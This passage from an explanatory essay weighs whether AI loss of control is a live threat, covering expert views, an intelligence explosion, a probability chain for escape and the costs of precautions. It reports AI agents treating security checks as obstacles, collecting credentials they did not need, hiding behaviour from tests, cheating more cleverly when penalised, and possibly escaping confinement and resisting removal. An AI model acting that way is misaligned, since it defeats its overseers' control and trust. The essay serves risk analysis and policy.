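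He and the sceptics disagree about how easily those missing elements could appear. Christiano argues that training produces models that seek high scores, and that penalising them for cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly. The Hugging Face agents already treated automated security checks as obstacles, so agents might come to treat people who block their way as obstacles too. But there is no comparable evidence of an ambition to take over, the element that would make the loss of control last.

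Other heads of AI companies emphasise different dangers. Rai reports that Altman told the UN Security Council in September that AI systems could advance faster than people and institutions can monitor them. People could then lose control without any break-in, because oversight was too slow. In October Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind described the agents' attacks as early warning shots. He said current systems can't yet do the damage that may become possible in the coming years, but that major incidents could come as early as 2027. His forecast was about security breaches, so it supports the claim about damage more than the claim that people will lose control.

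### If AI took over AI research

In September, 22 researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, published a paper that gives a reason to think the missing abilities could arrive quickly. According to HotNews.ro's *„Nașii AI” sunt îngrijorați că tehnologia va cunoaște o „explozie” periculoasă*, they describe an "intelligence explosion" in which AI speeds up AI research so much that years of progress take months or less.

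AI systems would do research that produced better AI systems, which would do the next round of research faster. InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek article on the paper, reports Anthropic's estimate that its systems did 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August with only general direction from people, compared with about 1 per cent early in the year. A few thousand people now develop the most advanced models, and full automation could add the equivalent of millions more. The authors fear that people would lose oversight of this research and permanently lose control of very powerful systems. 최's *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대…“지능 폭발 땐 인류 멸망”* (2026) reports that they warn of human extinction in the extreme case.

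Breaking into computers plays a smaller part here than in Wiblin's argument. AI systems doing a company's research would probably already have wide access to its computers, because they would need it. Skill at exploitation would matter mainly if people tried to take that access away.

The authors acknowledge that an intelligence explosion may never happen. Hardware limits, diminishing returns from research or the difficulty of automating all of the work could slow or prevent it. The authors include senior people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, who signed in a personal capacity. LeCun, who shared computing's Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not take part.

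### Why sceptics expect people to keep control

LeCun gave one reason for his doubts in *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 essay with the neuroscientist Anthony Zador. They argued that the drive to dominate comes from evolution, not from intelligence, so machines won't have it unless people build it in. This is a good answer to the assumption that a clever machine must want power, but it doesn't fully answer the worry that agents will seek power as a means to something else. Almost any task is easier with more resources and without interruption, and the Hugging Face agents collected credentials they didn't need for their tests.

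LeCun also argues that language models can't reach human-level intelligence because they lack an understanding of the physical world. An AI system evidently doesn't need that understanding to break into a computer network, though it might need it to keep a power station running after the staff had walked out.

In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people can control AI systems without perfecting the systems' aims, with methods that other industries already use, such as auditing, monitoring, fail-safes and giving each system only the access it needs. They also expect companies to trust AI with important work only after it has proved reliable at less important work, which would reveal dangerous behavior early.

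The Hugging Face attack supports both sides. OpenAI had neglected several of these methods, which suggests that companies won't always use them. But the agents' dangerous habits came to light while the harm was still small, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. The evidence about concealment is a bigger problem for their view, because a model that recognises tests might behave well on unimportant work and badly later. Kapoor helped write the International report, and Narayanan and Hinton advised on it, which may explain why it describes the disagreement in detail without settling it.

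Marcus has long argued that language models are unreliable in unfamiliar situations. The disaster he accepts as possible, a regional internet outage, is much smaller than those Amodei and Christiano warn of.

### What the experts' probabilities refer to

People's probability estimates often change meaning when others repeat them. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic CEO warns of AI-driven botnet 'swarm' taking over the entire internet* reports that the AI researcher Evan Hubinger gave a 10 per cent chance of human extinction "by the end of the decade". But his post, quoted in the same article, put the chance that AI kills all humans at ">10% within the next decade". The article thus shortened the period from about ten years to about four and turned a minimum into an exact figure.

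Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, wrote in a post that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all" by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability in that sentence. If Hubinger's minimum of 10 per cent were spread evenly over ten years, about 4 per cent would fall before the end of 2030, and less if the danger grew over time. Hubinger's reason was that nobody yet has a plan for aligning superintelligence, so his estimate is weak evidence about the danger from current hacking skills.

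Christiano's best-known estimate is also conditional, putting the chance of an AI takeover at "something like a coin flip" if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. He hopes people will do better, but he thinks the risk would remain exceptionally high even with realistic policies.

Surveys include more people, but their results can depend on how the question is worded. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers. They asked some for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, and the median answer was 5 per cent. They asked others for the chance that an inability to control AI would cause the same outcome, and the median was 10 per cent. The second figure should not be higher than the first, because losing control is only one way AI could cause that outcome.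 If rewording the question can double the answer, neither figure is precise.

In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave a 3 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median for superforecasters, who have a strong record of predicting near-term events, was 0.38 per cent. Months of debate among the participants barely narrowed the gap.

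In the more recent MIT FutureTech survey, the risk of AI systems developing dangerous capabilities ranked among the five most severe of 24, but Rai gives no probability for that risk. None of these surveys included a question on how likely it is that skill at exploiting software will lead to a lasting loss of control.

### Multiplying the chain

A better way to estimate that risk is to break it into steps. Suppose someone gives these invented probabilities for the next ten years:

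- There is a 90 per cent chance that an AI system becomes skilled enough to break out of a well-run developer's confinement.
- If that happens, there is a 50 per cent chance that such a system breaks out without instruction.
- If it does, there is a 20 per cent chance that it keeps running despite people's efforts to remove it.
- If it keeps running, there is a 10 per cent chance that it causes a trillion dollars' worth of damage.

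The chance of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1, or about 1 per cent. Each number after the first is the chance of a step given that the earlier steps have happened. The third, for example, is the chance that an AI system resists removal once it has broken out. The chance that AI systems in general do so may seem tiny today, partly because most never break out, but the earlier numbers already account for the possibility that none does.

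Leaving out this condition can change the answer a great deal. In this example, the chance that the first three steps all happen is 9 per cent. Using that figure for the third step, instead of 20 per cent, would count the doubts about the first two steps twice and give a final estimate of 0.4 per cent. Making the same mistake at the fourth step as well would make the estimate about 25 times too low.

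The chain also shows how much each piece of evidence should matter. If another incident convinced this person that an AI system was 80 per cent likely to break out without instruction, the total would rise from 0.9 to about 1.4 per cent. Proof that an AI system could survive determined efforts to remove it would raise the original total to 4.5 per cent. The estimate covers only one route to disaster, and others, such as a criminal deliberately releasing a model, would add to the total.

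### What makes a threat live

A threat is live if it is likely enough, given the stakes, to justify precautions now, even if it is not probable. A homeowner who never expects to have a fire may still be sensible to buy a smoke alarm.

The comparison depends on the precaution as well as the danger. Suppose a loss of control would cost a trillion dollars, above every monetary threshold for catastrophe mentioned so far, and a two-billion-dollar precaution would halve the chance of it over ten years.

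| Chance without the precaution | Expected loss | Expected saving from the precaution | Worth $2 billion? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | $10 billion | $5 billion | Yes |
| 0.4 per cent | $4 billion | $2 billion | Breaks even |
| 0.1 per cent | $1 billion | $0.5 billion | No |

If the precaution reduced the chance by only a tenth, it would save $1 billion in the first row and no longer be worth its price. If the disaster also killed a million people, and each life were valued at $10 million, the total loss would be $11 trillion. The original precaution would then be worthwhile even in the last row, because it would save $5.5 billion.

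Some precautions are cheap enough to justify at much lower probabilities. A company can disconnect its riskiest tests from the internet, have staff watch for alerts at night, and stop a run when agents start using an unapproved channel. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* also calls for continuous study and monitoring of systems as skilled at hacking as Mythos, in case they could power fully autonomous agents. At a chance of one in 10,000, a trillion-dollar disaster has an expected cost of 100 million dollars, so spending a few million on such precautions would be worthwhile if they removed a good part of that expected cost.

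An estimate much lower than one in 10,000 is hard to defend. Someone who accepts the first two probabilities in the chain would have to put the combined chance of the last two steps below about one in 4,500. People have a good record of stopping AI agents, but it is too short to support that much confidence, and the agents mostly didn't resist. Loss of control is therefore already enough of a threat to justify cheap precautions, even though most of what it requires has never happened.

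A general slowdown is much harder to justify. The Los Angeles Times reports that Amodei wrote in an essay that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used it to make AI systems safer. But suppose the delay cost 600 billion dollars in lost benefits and halved the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. Even if the disaster were otherwise certain, the expected saving would be only 500 billion dollars. The case for slowing down therefore depends on the risk of much greater harm, such as many millions of deaths or human extinction.

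### When tiny probabilities justify anything

Once the possible harm is great enough, almost any precaution can seem worthwhile. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people amounts to eight expected deaths. If the calculation also includes a million billion people who might otherwise live in the future, the expected toll rises to a million. Anyone could then demand huge sums by describing a disaster that nobody can fully rule out.

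This objection defeats arguments that rely only on the size of the harm. It is weaker against an estimate of 1 per cent, or even one in 10,000, because societies routinely act on smaller risks. Aircraft makers, for instance, must show that a catastrophic failure of a system is extremely improbable, which usually means less than one in a billion per hour of flight. Engineers can support that figure with tests and long experience, but the International report notes that computer scientists can't yet give similar numerical assurances about AI. People should therefore look for evidence behind each step and give little weight to an overall estimate that depends on steps with no evidence.

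### What precautions cost

Precautions can also add to the danger. A delay could deprive network defenders of better tools for finding flaws, and the International report warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work.

A slowdown could also backfire by letting less cautious developers catch up, as Anthropic has argued. Suppose a careful company would have a 1 per cent chance of losing control of the most advanced model if it built that model first, while a careless rival would have a 3 per cent chance. If the careful company has an 80 per cent chance of being first, the overall risk is 1.4 per cent. If it slows down, its own risk halves, but its chance of being first falls to 40 per cent, and the overall risk rises to 2 per cent.

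According to TechRadar, Amodei wants companies to coordinate their pace and democracies to keep their lead over autocracies, and he considers a global agreement to pause unlikely. Coordination helps only if the less careful developers also take part, but disconnecting a dangerous test from the internet reduces a company's own risk whatever its rivals do.

### Competing for attention

Big Technology argues that people using AI are more likely to cause a disaster than a rogue AI acting alone. The criminal campaigns of 2026 support this, since attackers with ordinary motives have already used AI against hundreds of organisations. A regulator focused only on AI takeover could easily neglect hospitals running software with known flaws.

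*Assessing the Empirical Evidence* advises regulators neither to dismiss loss of control nor to take resources away from risks with stronger evidence. It points out that risks with complicated causes tend to look less well supported even when they are just as dangerous, so regulators shouldn't expect the same kind of evidence for every risk.

Criminal misuse and loss of control compete for resources less than they seem to, because some work addresses both. Testing whether an AI system can copy itself can help estimate both risks, since that ability matters whether a criminal releases the system or it escapes. Patching a hospital's computers protects them from both ransomware gangs and runaway agents. But checking whether a model hides its plans from its developer does little to stop a criminal who is using an obedient model, so regulators still have to decide how many staff to assign to such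 checks.
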